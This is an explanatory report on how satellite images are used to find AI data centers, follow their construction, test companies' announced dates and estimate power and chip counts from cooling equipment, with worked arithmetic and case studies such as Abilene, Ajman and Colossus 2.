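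Cost is therefore a serious obstacle for a newspaper or a small research group, but less so for a government, which may also have its own satellites. A government would still have to rule out the many buildings that look like data centers but are not.

### Why most hits would be wrong

Suppose a region has a million large buildings, of which 1,000 are AI data centers. A program examines an image of each building. It correctly flags 90 percent of the data centers and wrongly flags 1 percent of the other buildings. These numbers are invented, but they show why a program that seems accurate can still give poor results:

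correct hits = 1,000 × 0.90 = 900

false alarms = 999,000 × 0.01 = 9,990

share of hits that are correct = 900 / (900 + 9,990) = about 8 percent

Only about one flagged building in 12 would be an AI data center. Checking all 10,890 hits with SkyFi's cheapest 30 cm order would cost about $1.2 million. The share of correct hits depends heavily on the false-alarm rate:

| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Share of hits that are correct |
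|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,990 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 47% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 90% |

A second check can make the remaining hits much more reliable. If it had the same error rates as the first and its errors were independent, 810 data centers and about 100 other buildings would pass both, so 89 percent of the remaining hits would be correct. The two checks together would miss 190 of the 1,000 data centers. In practice, the errors would not be fully independent, since a factory with cooling towers and a substation could wrongly pass both checks.

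A lead is so valuable because it leaves the program far fewer other buildings to mistake for data halls. Suppose a newspaper reports that Amazon has data centers in a county with 200 large buildings, and 10 of those buildings are data halls. By the same arithmetic, the original program would produce nine correct hits and about two false alarms, so more than 80 percent of its hits would be correct.

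Cryptocurrency mines would be an especially common source of false alarms because they are also large buildings full of hot computers. Koopmanschap and Barten, whose paper compares ways to enforce AI treaties, cite a 2024 US government count of 137 domestic mining sites with an estimated combined capacity of 10,275 MW, or an average of 75 MW each. The largest reach 500 MW.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, argues that satellites can easily see the electrical equipment that a large data center needs. It points out that even public images show the transmission lines of aluminum smelters and desalination plants, which use comparable amounts of power. A large power line, too, could therefore lead an analyst to a smelter instead of a data center.

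Ordinary data centers are even harder to rule out. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites a 2024 estimate that more than 80 percent of data center power consumption had nothing to do with AI. The AI share has probably risen since, but even a program that recognized data centers perfectly would flag many sites that an AI treaty does not cover.

### What software can do so far

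The Federation of American Scientists considers satellite images "not well suited" to finding data centers from scratch. It doubts this is feasible even for sites of 50 to 100 MW or more, because their buildings may look too generic. It says automatic detection would need many training images and an accurate model, and calls the idea "primarily conceptual at present".

No published work from 2026 seems to have found unknown data centers across a whole country. But calling such searches "conceptual" is slightly too strong, because in 2025 the researcher Joshua Clymer published a program for recognizing data centers, and other fields already use technology for searching large areas.

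*Global Renewables Watch* (2025) maps commercial solar farms and onshore wind turbines around the world. It uses machine learning on high-resolution images from the second quarter of 2024 and dates construction as far back as October 2017. One earlier effort that it cites processed 550 terabytes of images, which took 20,000 hours on GPUs and a million hours of other processor time, or about six weeks on a thousand processors. Removing false alarms still takes a lot of human labor.

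Solar farms and wind turbines are easier for this kind of software to detect than data centers. They are much more common, so training examples are easier to collect, and few other things look like them. Epoch AI's whole database would supply only 99 examples of data centers, in designs that range from Amazon's plain halls to Meta's tents.

A researcher with only a few examples could instead try a similarity search, which Google's *Similarity Search with Satellite Embedding Dataset* explains. An embedding is a list of numbers that summarizes what satellites recorded at one spot, and similar places have similar lists. The user marks a few known examples, and a program multiplies their numbers with those of every other pixel to get a similarity score. Pixels that score above a chosen threshold are possible matches, which the user then checks by eye.

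Google's tutorial does not apply this method to data centers. The method would probably be useful for listing candidates, but the threshold creates the same tradeoff as before. A low threshold fills the list with warehouses, while a high one finds only close copies of the examples and misses new designs, which may be the ones nobody has reported.

### How much of the world's capacity Epoch AI has found

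In November 2025, Epoch AI's database covered an estimated 15 percent of the AI computing capacity that chip makers had delivered worldwide, as 404 Media reported. By December 3, 2026, Epoch AI put its coverage at 46 percent, with a 90 percent interval of 30 to 79 percent. The database grew by 24 sites between its August 4, 2026 update and the end of November.

Epoch AI estimates coverage by comparing the computing capacity of its listed sites with the total from its database of chip sales. The uncovered share could be anything from about a fifth to more than two thirds. This range is wide presumably because both numbers are uncertain.

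Not all of this missing capacity is secret. Epoch AI looks for the largest sites first and, with some exceptions, leaves out data centers that began operating before 2024. It also says that it can miss sites too obscure to appear in the news or in other databases, and that many sites under 100 MW could add up to a significant amount. Fifty sites of 20 MW, for example, have as much power as one 1 GW campus but take far more work to find and study. Some of the missing sites may already be listed in a commercial directory but not yet examined.

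The rise from 15 to 46 percent is also only weak evidence that satellites are good at finding unknown sites. Epoch AI, a small organization, gets most of its leads from text, so the increase may come mainly from reading more documents.

China is a better test of what images can do alone, because public permits and company statements are harder to find there. Globaia's *The Build-out*, a visualization of Epoch AI's data, counted three Chinese sites among 86. It attributes the low number to what outsiders can verify from open sources and warns against reading it as a measure of how much China is building. Epoch AI even accepts smaller sites abroad than in the United States to improve geographic balance.

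Satellites pass over Hebei as readily as over Ohio, so fewer Chinese sites should be missing if images were enough to find large data centers. The main cause of the gap is probably a lack of documents, though indoor substations or the time Epoch AI has spent on each country may also contribute.

Sales records can show how much capacity is missing without showing where it is. Koopmanschap and Barten use earlier figures from Epoch AI, which had traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million advanced AI chips produced worldwide, or 78 percent, to the companies that owned them. Its list of sites covered only 15 percent at the time. Of the remaining 4.5 million chips, about 1.1 million were in a category for China and 3.4 million belonged to other owners, some known and some not. Koopmanschap and Barten think further research could trace many of these, leaving around a million chips unaccounted for,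 which is a rough upper limit on the size of the largest unknown site.

### Satellites in AI agreements

Researchers who study how to verify international AI agreements tend to rate satellites more highly. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) classed satellite images as a "national technical means", an arms control term for a method a country can use without the other side's permission. They suggested finding possible data centers with machine learning, which researchers had already used in work on nuclear weapons, but they did not test the idea.

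They also pointed to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. The Federation of American Scientists likewise cites the IAEA's satellite image team as evidence that images can help verify an agreement. This is a good precedent, but mainly for confirming information. According to Wasil and colleagues, the IAEA uses images to evaluate what countries have told it about their nuclear activities and to plan inspections. It therefore usually starts with a declaration, much as Epoch AI starts with a news story or a permit. In another of their examples, the Open Nuclear Network found signs of new tunnels at China's Lop Nur nuclear test site, which was also already known.

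The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would use satellites in a similar way. Countries would declare their computing facilities, and satellite images would help reveal major differences between the declared facilities and the real ones. An inspector with a list of declared sites could rule out thousands of candidates in advance, which would considerably reduce false alarms. A large data center missing from the list would be suspicious for that reason alone.

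Governments could also get leads that researchers cannot. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests collecting information from companies that supply data centers, because these facilities need many specialized components besides chips. A large order for chillers that matches no declared data center would give analysts a region or even an address to examine.

### Testing the 10 MW claim

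Koopmanschap and Barten say that satellites reliably detect data centers above about 10 MW, enough for around 10,000 H100 chips, which is a stronger claim than most sources make. If this is right, satellites could find sites a hundredth the size of the largest campuses. The Federation of American Scientists disagrees, and doubts that analysts can reliably find sites even five or ten times that size.

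The main evidence for this claim is a test of Clymer's program. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the program correctly identified every data center above 10 MW in the sample and missed all four below it (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW). The smallest was a university cluster. A change near this size is also expected on physical grounds, because cooling towers and large water-cooled chiller plants are only economical above 5 to 10 MW.

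This evidence is encouraging, but it falls well short of showing that satellites can find any data center above 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten do not state how many large sites were in the sample, and the strength of the evidence depends heavily on that number. A program that detects only 74 percent of large sites would have a 5 percent chance of finding every site in a sample of 10. With 30 sites, a perfect score would rule out detection rates below about 90 percent with 95 percent confidence, and with 100 sites, it would rule out rates below about 97 percent.

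The paper doesn't give a false-alarm rate either. A program that labeled every building a data center would also find all the large ones. Clymer's program missed four small sites, so it clearly didn't do that, but this is little evidence of how it would handle a million warehouses and factories. As the earlier example shows, even at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, false alarms would far outnumber correct hits.

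Known data centers may also be easier to recognize than unknown ones, partly because conspicuous sites attract more attention. A test on known sites could therefore overestimate the detection rate for unknown ones. Amazon's standard halls are hard to identify with any method that relies on visible cooling equipment, and its campuses can be far larger than 10 MW.

Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their threshold comes from a single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may do better. In an appendix, they say satellites are most useful as a "first filter" for sites above this size, supported by other evidence. This description is more convincing than the claim of reliable detection, and much closer to the Federation's position. All of this applies to sites that nobody is trying to hide, and deliberate concealment could keep satellites from detecting even much larger ones.

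### Budget, size and cooperation

The Federation is right about most journalists, campaigners and small research groups. They cannot buy sharp images of a whole province or check 10,000 false alarms, and free images are either too coarse or too old for a reliable search. At least in the United States, they are likely to find more new sites in an afternoon of searching permit records than in an afternoon of searching satellite images.

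The treaty researchers have a stronger case when the searcher is a government and the target is very large. Searching Inner Mongolia once with 30 cm images would cost about $27 million at list prices, less than a thousandth of the $32 billion cost of Stargate Abilene. Few other sites resemble a campus of several square kilometers with hundreds of megawatts of cooling, so the number of false alarms should be manageable. Such a campus also takes about two years to build, so analysts would have many chances to notice it.

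Satellites become much less useful if an agreement has to cover small sites. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart consider a cluster of 5,000 chips, which needs about 6 MW, as much electricity as 5,500 American homes. They expect that a country could hide such sites. Twenty of them would hold 100,000 chips, and improvements in distributed training, which splits the work among several locations, could let them train one large model together.

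Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking AI chips from the factory onward as the main method, and monitoring data centers as well. Fewer than 20 factories make these chips, so counting the chips as they leave is much easier than searching the world for the data centers that use them.

The gap is even larger for the draft superintelligence treaty, which would require monitoring any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100 chips, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. At the roughly 1 kilowatt per chip they assume, 16 chips use 16 kilowatts, which is about a six-hundredth of their 10 MW threshold and too little to make a building identifiable by satellite.

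A fixed limit in megawatts also allows more computing over time. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that AI chips' computing speed per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year. If that continued for five years, a 10 MW site could hold about ten times as much computing capacity as it can now and might look no different from above.

Cooperation matters because it can let inspectors into a building to determine whether it holds AI chips, a cryptocurrency mine or an ordinary data center. Even sharp satellite images rarely show this. In the example with a million buildings and a 1 percent false-alarm rate, inspectors would have to visit an average of 12 flagged buildings to find each AI data center. If the agreement allowed only ten visits a year, they would probably find at most one or two. With a false-alarm rate of 0.01 percent, about nine of the ten visits would be to AI data centers.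 Declarations, supplier records and chip sales can help inspectors choose which buildings to visit.

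## Following construction and checking announced dates

Once an analyst has confirmed a site's location, a series of images can show how fast the company is building and whether its announced dates are realistic. Images are useful for catching premature claims that land has been cleared, steel erected or a roof completed. They are less reliable for the last few months of a project, when a building can look finished from above long before its computers are running.

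### The visible stages

The Federation of American Scientists divides construction into eight stages. It doesn't define the "data hall planning" stage, but this is presumably when builders level the ground and mark out each building.

| Stage | What appears from above | Free 10 m image | Sharp image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site clearing | Bare ground with straight edges, new roads | Enough | Adds fences and storage units |
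| Data hall planning | Level pads, outlines of buildings | Sometimes enough | Shows how many halls to expect |
| Foundations | Dark base layers, pale concrete slabs | Shows a change of color, but not its cause | Needed |
| Steel frame | Thin lines and their shadows | Rarely enough | Needed |
| Roofing | An even, usually white rectangle | Enough | Shows which parts are unfinished |
| Cladding | Outer walls, mostly hidden | Not enough | Helps only if the satellite is tilted |
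| Cooling and substations | Rows of machines, a gray yard | May show the yard | Needed |
| Commissioning | Fewer trucks, more parked cars | Not enough | Gives clues, not proof |

Different parts of a large campus are usually at different stages of construction. In June 2026, the Stargate site in New Mexico had earthworks, level pads and structural work on its main buildings, but no finished roofs, according to Epoch AI's *Satellite explorer*. Early stages can be ambiguous even in a sharp image. Epoch AI's *Start Campus Sines Data Campus*, about a site in Portugal, says only that two black outlines on the ground suggest two new buildings.

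Satellite images may show how the inside of a hall will be arranged only at the foundation stage. The Federation says images taken before the roof goes on could show where the rows of racks will stand, which would help estimate capacity. This is a good reason to buy one sharp image early, although there is no cooling equipment to count yet.

After the roof, the schedule gets much harder to read. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* uses a rule of thumb that a building starts operating five months after its roof is complete. Epoch AI's own dates show how much this varies:

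| Building | Image showing the finished roof | Estimated start of operation | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Building 16 | September 26, 2025 | March 23, 2026 | 6 months |
| Stargate Abilene, Building 4 | September 26, 2025 | May 23, 2026 | 8 months |
| Meta Prometheus, Building 18 | October 14, 2025 | November 30, 2026 | 13 months |

The true intervals may be slightly longer, because each roof could have been complete before the satellite passed. Prometheus took longest because the gas power plants for its tents were not ready, so an analyst would have learned more from images of the plants than of the halls.

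A building can take months to open after its machinery is installed. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the first building's cooling equipment and generators looked complete in September 2025, but it did not start operating until April 2026. At Vineland, New Jersey, a building with a reported startup date of October 2025 had cooling units across its roof, but a thermal drone survey found them cold, according to SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures*.

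### Ajman: one true claim and one doubtful one

On October 15, 2024, Khazna announced that it had broken ground on a 100 MW data center in Ajman, with 20 halls of 5 MW each. A Sentinel-2 image from the day before shows the outline of the site and the start of a road, which supports the claim that construction had begun.

Khazna also said the site would be running by the third quarter of 2025, less than a year away, and complete within 15 months. The Federation of American Scientists notes that most data centers take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning.

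The claim from April 21, 2025, that the "steel structures" were complete is doubtful. An image from August 22, four months later, still shows exposed foundations at the eastern end, with no steel on them. This is stronger evidence than the Federation's main evidence, an image of unfinished foundations from April 3, because the builders could in principle have caught up in the 18 days before the claim.

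The Federation suggests that the press release was either optimistic or timed to make the project look more advanced. But it also notes that Khazna may have meant something other than the visible metal framing, so the images contradict only the most natural reading of the claim.

In the April 2025 update, Khazna also gave a much more believable date of December 2026 for completing the "initial project phase". That is about 15 months after the end of the quarter in which it had first promised to be running. The new date may cover only part of the project, so the full delay could be longer. The roof was well advanced in November 2025, which would leave about a year for the remaining work. That is reasonable compared with the intervals at the American sites.

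The wording of an announcement caused a similar problem in Amarillo, Texas, where the developer Fermi America raised $746 million from investors for what it said would be the world's largest data center. It planned to finish its first million square feet by April 2026 and have 1 GW running by the end of the year. Its website said the "initial phase of construction" was complete, but Cleanview's *The World's Largest Planned Data Center Is Running Into Trouble* (2026) found that the company had not started its first buildings and that the site looked essentially the same in April as in February. By comparison, the developer Crusoe finished its first building shell at Abilene within six months.

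Fermi said it had paused work while waiting for an air permit, which it received in late February. The satellite images showed no significant construction after that, though they could not have shown why work had paused. Cleanview concluded that the project was at least a year behind the schedule in Fermi's stock market filing.

### Are 40 percent of projects late?

On April 16, 2026, the Financial Times reported that almost 40 percent of American data center projects were at risk of falling behind schedule, according to PYMNTS's *Permitting Hurdles and Labor Shortages Threaten AI Data Center Timelines*. The figure came from SynMax and covered projects due in 2026. Falling behind schedule meant missing the planned date by more than three months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction*.

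Accounts of the method differ. Tom's Hardware describes satellite images that were then checked against company statements, permits and interviews. SynMax's *You Knew Before the Financial Times Did* says its analysis uses observation alone, without permits or interviews. Someone else probably did the checking, since the Greek trade site Infocom credits the firm IIR Energy with comparing the findings with permits.

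SynMax records when land clearing starts and when the first structure goes up, then uses the build times of past projects to estimate when the new one will come online. It published four examples from April 2026:

| Unit | First structure | Company's date | SynMax's median estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DC01 | March 3, 2026 | June 30, 2026 | April 20, 2027 |
| CMH-02-1 | November 13, 2025 | June 30, 2026 | December 31, 2026 |
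| CMH-02-2 | March 24, 2026 | December 31, 2027 | May 11, 2027 |
| CLT04 | None yet | June 30, 2026 | December 12, 2027 |

For each of the three units with structures, the estimated date is exactly 413 days after the first structure was observed. SynMax seems to have added a typical build time to that date without adjusting for anything else about the building. This is a sensible starting point, and a simple method is enough to show that CLT04, which was still bare land in April, would not open in June. But the estimates are less reliable for an unusually fast builder or a site waiting for electricity.

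Infocom also reports SynMax's finding that 60 percent of projects due in 2027 had not started basic foundation work. By the same arithmetic, if a building takes 413 days from its first structure, one due on December 31, 2027 doesn't need that structure until November 13, 2026. Many of these projects could therefore have been on schedule in April.

The data firm Sightline Climate separately warned in February 2026 that up to half of the world's data center projects due that year could face delays, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). Up to 11 GW of the planned capacity showed no signs of construction. Because data centers typically take 12 to 18 months to build, little of that capacity could open before the end of the year.

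### The Texas sites and the companies' denials

The most detailed example in the coverage is a campus in Shackelford County, Texas, that the developer Vantage is building for Oracle and OpenAI, with ten buildings and 1.4 GW of IT power planned. Tom's Hardware gives a delivery date in the second half of 2026, but SynMax's images from early April showed only six cleared plots, with work under way on one. SynMax thought one building might be ready by the end of the year but considered 2027 more realistic. It also saw only one building under construction at another OpenAI site, in Milam County.

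All three companies denied the delays. OpenAI said its build-out was on schedule and would accelerate. Oracle said each data center it was developing for OpenAI was moving forward on time. SB Energy, which is building the Milam County site, said it was on pace to be one of the fastest of its kind. None of these quoted statements gives a completion date, so they contain little to check.

Later evidence from Shackelford partly supports both sides. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* reports that an April 14 image shows steel going up for three buildings and roofing on the first, which is more progress than SynMax described. But state filings list completion dates of February 15, 2027 for the first building and May 2028 for the last. Epoch AI adds six months to each date for installing and testing equipment, so it expects the first building to start operating in August 2027.

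Whether the first building counts as late depends on what Vantage promised. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) explains that Vantage's late-2026 date was for handing over this building alone to the tenant, not for turning on the computers. Completion in February would be about six weeks after the end of 2026, well within SynMax's three-month threshold. If Vantage had promised a running data center, August would be more than seven months late. Comparing the date for one building with the capacity of all ten makes the delay look much worse than either figure.

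The Milam County site had steel framing and some roofing on its first building by March 23, and filings gave an October delivery date. Epoch AI does not expect the whole site to be finished until the end of 2028 (*OpenAI Stargate Milam*).

Abilene is a better test of OpenAI's statement because more of it is now complete. According to Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed*, the plan in March 2026 was to finish the remaining six of its eight buildings by mid-year. On September 10, Oracle said that six of the eight had been delivered and gave no date for the other two. Abilene therefore fell months behind that schedule.

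Companies also change their target dates, so a project can meet its latest target and still be late against its original one. SynMax now records both targets. Any report of a delay should also give both and name the milestone, because "complete", "delivered" and "operational" can be many months apart.

### Counting construction starts

Recording when construction starts avoids much of the argument about when a building is finished. Cleanview counts a start when work on the foundation and steel begins, not when a company clears the land. From July through September 2026, American developers started 65 buildings with 8.4 GW of capacity. Capacity was down 28 percent from the second quarter, when developers started 96 buildings with a record 11.7 GW. It was still the third-biggest quarter on record and 55 percent above the same quarter of 2025.

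In October, starts rebounded to 4.6 GW, the second-highest monthly total on record. If November and December match that, the fourth quarter will set a record of about 14 GW. Cleanview says it is too early to call the third-quarter slowdown a trend.

The timing of a few large buildings can change the result. Three of October's starts, in West Virginia, Michigan and Texas, had a combined capacity of 1.63 GW. If they had started in September instead, the third-quarter total would have been about 10 GW, and the fall from the second quarter would have been 14 percent instead of 28. Cleanview checks images monthly, so a building that starts near the end of a quarter could easily be counted in the wrong quarter. The number of buildings is less sensitive, since moving these three would have raised the third-quarter count only from 65 to 68.

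Cleanview dates the first building at Stargate Michigan to May 2026. Epoch AI had already seen foundation work there in an image from March 12 and says construction on the site began in late 2025. Both may be right under different definitions, but mixing their dates would make the project look several months faster or slower than it was.

### Testing Epoch AI's forecasts

Analysts who check companies' announced dates also publish their own forecasts. In November 2025, Epoch AI forecast when five American sites would reach 1 GW of total facility power. More than a year later, its database has enough information to check those forecasts.

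The database now lists IT power, which must be converted to total facility power for the comparison. Epoch AI says total facility power is 20 to 50 percent higher, so the table shows each IT figure multiplied by 1.2 and by 1.5.

| Site | Forecast for 1 GW | IT power in the database | Total facility power | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | January 2026 | 910 MW on March 23, 2026 | 1,092–1,365 MW | About 2 months late |
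| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | 946 MW on June 15, 2026 | 1,135–1,419 MW | Up to 4 months late |
| Fayetteville | March 2026 | 636 MW on June 14, 2026 | 763–954 MW | Not reached |
| Prometheus | May 2026 | 676 MW on November 30, 2026 | 811–1,014 MW | Probably not reached |
| Abilene | July 2026 | 824 MW on November 1, 2026 | 989–1,236 MW | 3 to 4 months late |

All five forecasts were too early. For Abilene, the low end of the range is just short of 1 GW, but Epoch AI's more specific estimate of 147 MW per building gives 1,176 MW for all eight buildings. Colossus 2 may have reached 1 GW before June 15, because its previous entry, 490 MW, is from April 6. Epoch AI warns that a site may already be well past 1 GW by the time a new image or permit reveals it.

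Slow construction explains only some of the errors. Epoch AI had called Fayetteville, now known as Fairwater Atlanta, a borderline case. The site was about three months late and smaller than expected. All four of its buildings are now running, and Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* projects no further growth. Two more buildings are going up on the campus, but Epoch AI doesn't know whether Microsoft will use them.

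In April 2026, Epoch AI removed five ordinary data centers and a tent from its count for Prometheus after an industry expert said they did not hold the AI chips it had assumed, according to its *Changelog*. Power supply also caused delays. In *Meta Prometheus*, Epoch AI now expects 740 MW of IT power in January 2027 and 868 MW in July. If the ratio of total facility power to IT power is between 1.2 and 1.4, the site should pass 1 GW of total facility power sometime between those months.

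This test is also not fully independent, because some dates in the database are forecasts. Epoch AI dated Abilene's last two buildings by comparing Building 8 in March 2026 with Building 3 the previous September, when it had looked roughly the same. Building 3 was thought at the time to have needed seven more months from that stage, which put Building 8's date in early November. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, the database counted the new capacity on November 1, although Oracle had not announced a date. The November 30 date for Prometheus is similarly based on planning documents for its power plants.

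The evidence for the other delays is stronger. Oracle said in September that Abilene had 618 MW of IT power, too little for the site to have reached 1 GW by July. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* also found, from its own satellite analysis, that New Carlisle passed 1 GW in March 2026.

A building that looks finished can mislead an analyst, as happened at Abilene. In an image from March 24, Buildings 3 and 4 seemed complete, though fewer cars were parked beside them than beside the first two. On April 17, Epoch AI reported that four buildings were probably operating. Five days later, an Oracle post implied that only 200 MW was running, which matched two buildings, and Epoch AI halved its estimate. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* now says the next two started operating in late May. That may still be too early, because Cleanview, citing a Crusoe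 press release, reported in June that they were not yet online.

Epoch AI's forecasts were still better than some company claims. In January 2026, Elon Musk announced that Colossus 2 had reached 1 GW. According to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*, Epoch AI estimated from a satellite image that the site had only 350 MW of cooling and would not reach 1 GW until May. A later stock market filing by SpaceX, which now owns xAI, gives 210 MW of computing power for the site's first cluster and 220 MW for the second. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* dates the second cluster to April. The company's own figures support the satellite estimate much better than they support Musk's claim.

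Based on this record, an image-based forecast made a few months ahead is useful for judging whether a company's announced date is plausible, but an investor should probably allow several extra months. These forecasts are most reliable when the analyst can also see the power supply and knows which buildings belong to the project.

### When construction stops: Microsoft's Fairwater site

Satellite images can show that work has stopped, but they seldom show why. In January 2025, Microsoft paused early work on the second phase of its Fairwater campus in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin. The company said it was evaluating the project's scope and how recent changes in technology might affect the design, according to WPR's *Microsoft pauses construction on portions of Mount Pleasant project*. Work restarted, then stopped again by March on a 900-acre part of the campus. WPR's *Microsoft pauses construction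 on parts of Mount Pleasant site again* reported that Microsoft gave no reason for the second pause.

The first phase continued nearby while the second was paused, so someone watching only the second phase might have wrongly concluded that Microsoft was abandoning the site. In *Made in Wisconsin*, Microsoft later committed another $4 billion to a second data center of similar size. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* reports that by May 2026, builders had regraded the paused area for a new nine-building design.

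The pause affected the schedule. In November 2025, Epoch AI expected the first phase to open in March 2026 and the whole site to be operational by September 2027. The first building started in April 2026, a month later than forecast. Epoch AI now expects the nine redesigned buildings in May 2028, eight months after its earlier date for the full campus. Because the plan has changed, the eight-month difference is not purely a delay.

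Microsoft's description of the first building also shows why it is important to ask which schedule a company means. Microsoft (2026) said in June that it had completed the building "ahead of schedule". *Made in Wisconsin* had given early 2026 as the date for bringing it online, and April is at best the end of that period. The company may have been using an older plan for comparison, since it had told WPR only that the site would go online sometime in 2026.

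### Counting turbines in Memphis

Repeated images can also help check whether a company is complying with its permits. This was in dispute at xAI's Colossus site, which had 35 gas turbines although the permit process covered only 15. The decisive pictures were taken from an airplane on March 31, 2025, but the Federation of American Scientists says a satellite image could have shown the same thing. Its count of 12 turbines from satellite imagery that October supports this.

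The Federation calls the 35 turbines a "clear violation" of xAI's permitting rights, a legal judgment that the photographs alone cannot establish. They show how many turbines were on the site, but not how many were running or whether the rules treated temporary turbines differently from permanent ones. A fair account of the dispute also needs to include the permit and the regulator's interpretation of it.

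In July 2025, after xAI had begun removing the extra turbines, it received approval for 15 permanent ones. The October count is within that limit but covers only one day, so showing continued compliance would require more images.

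## From cooling equipment to power and chips

Once a data center has its cooling equipment, an analyst can use that equipment to estimate how much power the computers can draw. Nearly all of that power turns into heat, so computers drawing 100 MW give off about 100 MW of heat, which the cooling equipment must be able to remove.

The cooling equipment limits how much power the computers can draw. If it can remove only 100 MW of heat, the computers cannot draw much more than that for long, unless the operator brings in mobile coolers. They may draw much less if some of the cooling units are spares or the hall is still half empty. Estimating the number of chips from this limit takes several more steps, most of which depend on information that images don't contain.

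### From fans to megawatts

Epoch AI built its cooling model from manufacturers' specifications for hundreds of products. The model estimates how much heat one unit can remove from things an analyst can see: the type of equipment, the number and diameter of its fans, and the floor space it takes up. For an air-cooled chiller, the estimate comes from the number of fans. Cooling towers have a separate model. The next step is:

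IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

The cooling overhead accounts for the heat that power supplies and lights also give off inside the building. It must be between 1 and the peak PUE, since the cooling capacity lies between IT power and total facility power. A site with 100 MW of cooling and a peak PUE of 1.4 therefore has between 71 and 100 MW of IT power. Multiplying IT power by the peak PUE gives total facility power.

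Epoch AI's default peak PUEs are 1.2 for giant cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else. To support them, it cites average PUEs of 1.44 from the Uptime Institute for data centers of at least 30 MW, 1.35 from SemiAnalysis for a typical site that rents out space, and 1.09 from Google for its own sites in 2025. These are averages over time, and the peak should be slightly higher because cooling takes more electricity on hot days.

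An error in the peak PUE has little effect on a chip count estimated from the chillers, but it matters more when the estimate starts from a grid connection or a permit, which may give total facility power. Mistaking 140 MW of total facility power for IT power would inflate the chip count by 40 percent. This mistake is easy to make with OpenAI's Stargate sites because, according to Epoch AI, companies have not reported their power consistently.

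### A worked example

In September 2025, Epoch AI counted 121 air-cooled chillers at Colossus 2, Elon Musk's second data center in Memphis, and estimated that they could support 200 MW, or 1.65 MW each. If the estimate refers to IT power, a site where a sharp image shows 60 similar chillers would support about 100 MW of it.

The formula for the number of chips is:

chips = IT power / (chip power × 1.74)

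The factor of 1.74 covers everything else that counts as IT power. Part of it is for the rest of the server, such as ordinary processors, memory and networking, and the remaining factor of 1.14 is for IT equipment outside the AI servers. Epoch AI took the 1.74 from the specifications of Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, the standard 72-GPU rack, and also applies it to other manufacturers' servers. For Nvidia's other chips, it calculates the server part from their data sheets.

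Suppose the site uses the B200 GPUs found in those racks, which draw about 1,200 W each and have the computing speed of about 2.53 H100 chips:

100,000,000 W / (1,200 W × 1.74) = about 47,900 chips

47,900 × 2.53 = about 121,000 H100e

The first building at Stargate Abilene is a good check on this arithmetic. Epoch AI lists it at 103 MW of IT power, 50,000 chips and 127,000 H100e. For 103 MW, the formula gives 49,300 chips, within 2 percent of Epoch AI's figure.

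The result can be no more accurate than the power estimate. Epoch AI says that 80 percent of its IT power estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the example site's true IT power could easily be as low as 71 MW or as high as 140 MW. The table also shows the result if the analyst is wrong about the chips and the site has H100s. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* gives 139 MW for 100,000 H100s, or about 1,390 W of IT power each.

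| Case | IT power | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best estimate, B200 | 100 MW | 47,900 | 121,000 |
| Low power, B200 | 71 MW | 34,200 | 86,000 |
| High power, B200 | 140 MW | 67,000 | 169,000 |
| Best estimate, but the chips are H100s | 100 MW | 71,900 | 72,000 |
| Low power, and the chips are H100s | 71 MW | 51,400 | 51,000 |

Error in the power estimate alone makes the high figure about twice the low one. Adding uncertainty about chip type widens the range to 51,000–169,000 H100e, a factor of more than three. The H100 case has more chips than the best estimate but much less computing capacity, so a chip count is a poor guide to capacity unless the chip type is also known.

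A company's own chip count can be misleading too. A GB200 is a module that contains two B200 GPUs, but in Epoch AI's experience, people in the industry who say "50,000 GB200 NVL72 chips" usually mean 50,000 GPUs. Taking the phrase literally doubles the total. The power figure can usually show which count is right. For example, 100,000 B200 GPUs would need about 209 MW, twice what the first Abilene building has.

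Nvidia's data sheets can mislead in a similar way, because they normally list a speed that chips reach only with "sparsity", a shortcut that skips some of the calculations. This is double the speed that applies to most uses, so an analyst has to halve it before comparing the chip with one whose data sheet gives the ordinary figure.

Epoch AI also calculates cost directly from IT power, at $38 billion per gigawatt. That rate includes $26 billion for servers and networks and $12 billion for construction, regardless of which chips a site uses. If the power estimate is 40 percent too high, the cost estimate will be too. The $31.2 billion listed for Abilene is the site's 824 MW multiplied by this rate, so it doesn't give investors separate evidence of what Oracle and its partners spent.

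### How accurate the cooling model is

The best-known check comes from Google's data center in Omaha, where an aerial photograph shows seven cooling towers beside one building, each with two fans 5.5 m across. From these, the model gives a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit document gives the towers' capacity as 144,480 gallons of water a minute. Epoch AI converts this to megawatts with the industry's standard figures, 3 gallons a minute to a "cooling tower ton" and 4,396 W to a ton:

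144,480 / 3 × 4,396 W = 211.7 MW

The two figures differ by less than 1 percent, but the match is weaker evidence than it seems because the permit gives the flow of water, not the heat removed. The standard conversion from flow to heat assumes that the tower cools the water by 10 degrees Fahrenheit (5.6 degrees Celsius). If the water cools by only 5 degrees Fahrenheit, the same flow carries away half as much heat. An image cannot show the temperature of the water or, as the Federation of American Scientists points out, the speed of the fans.

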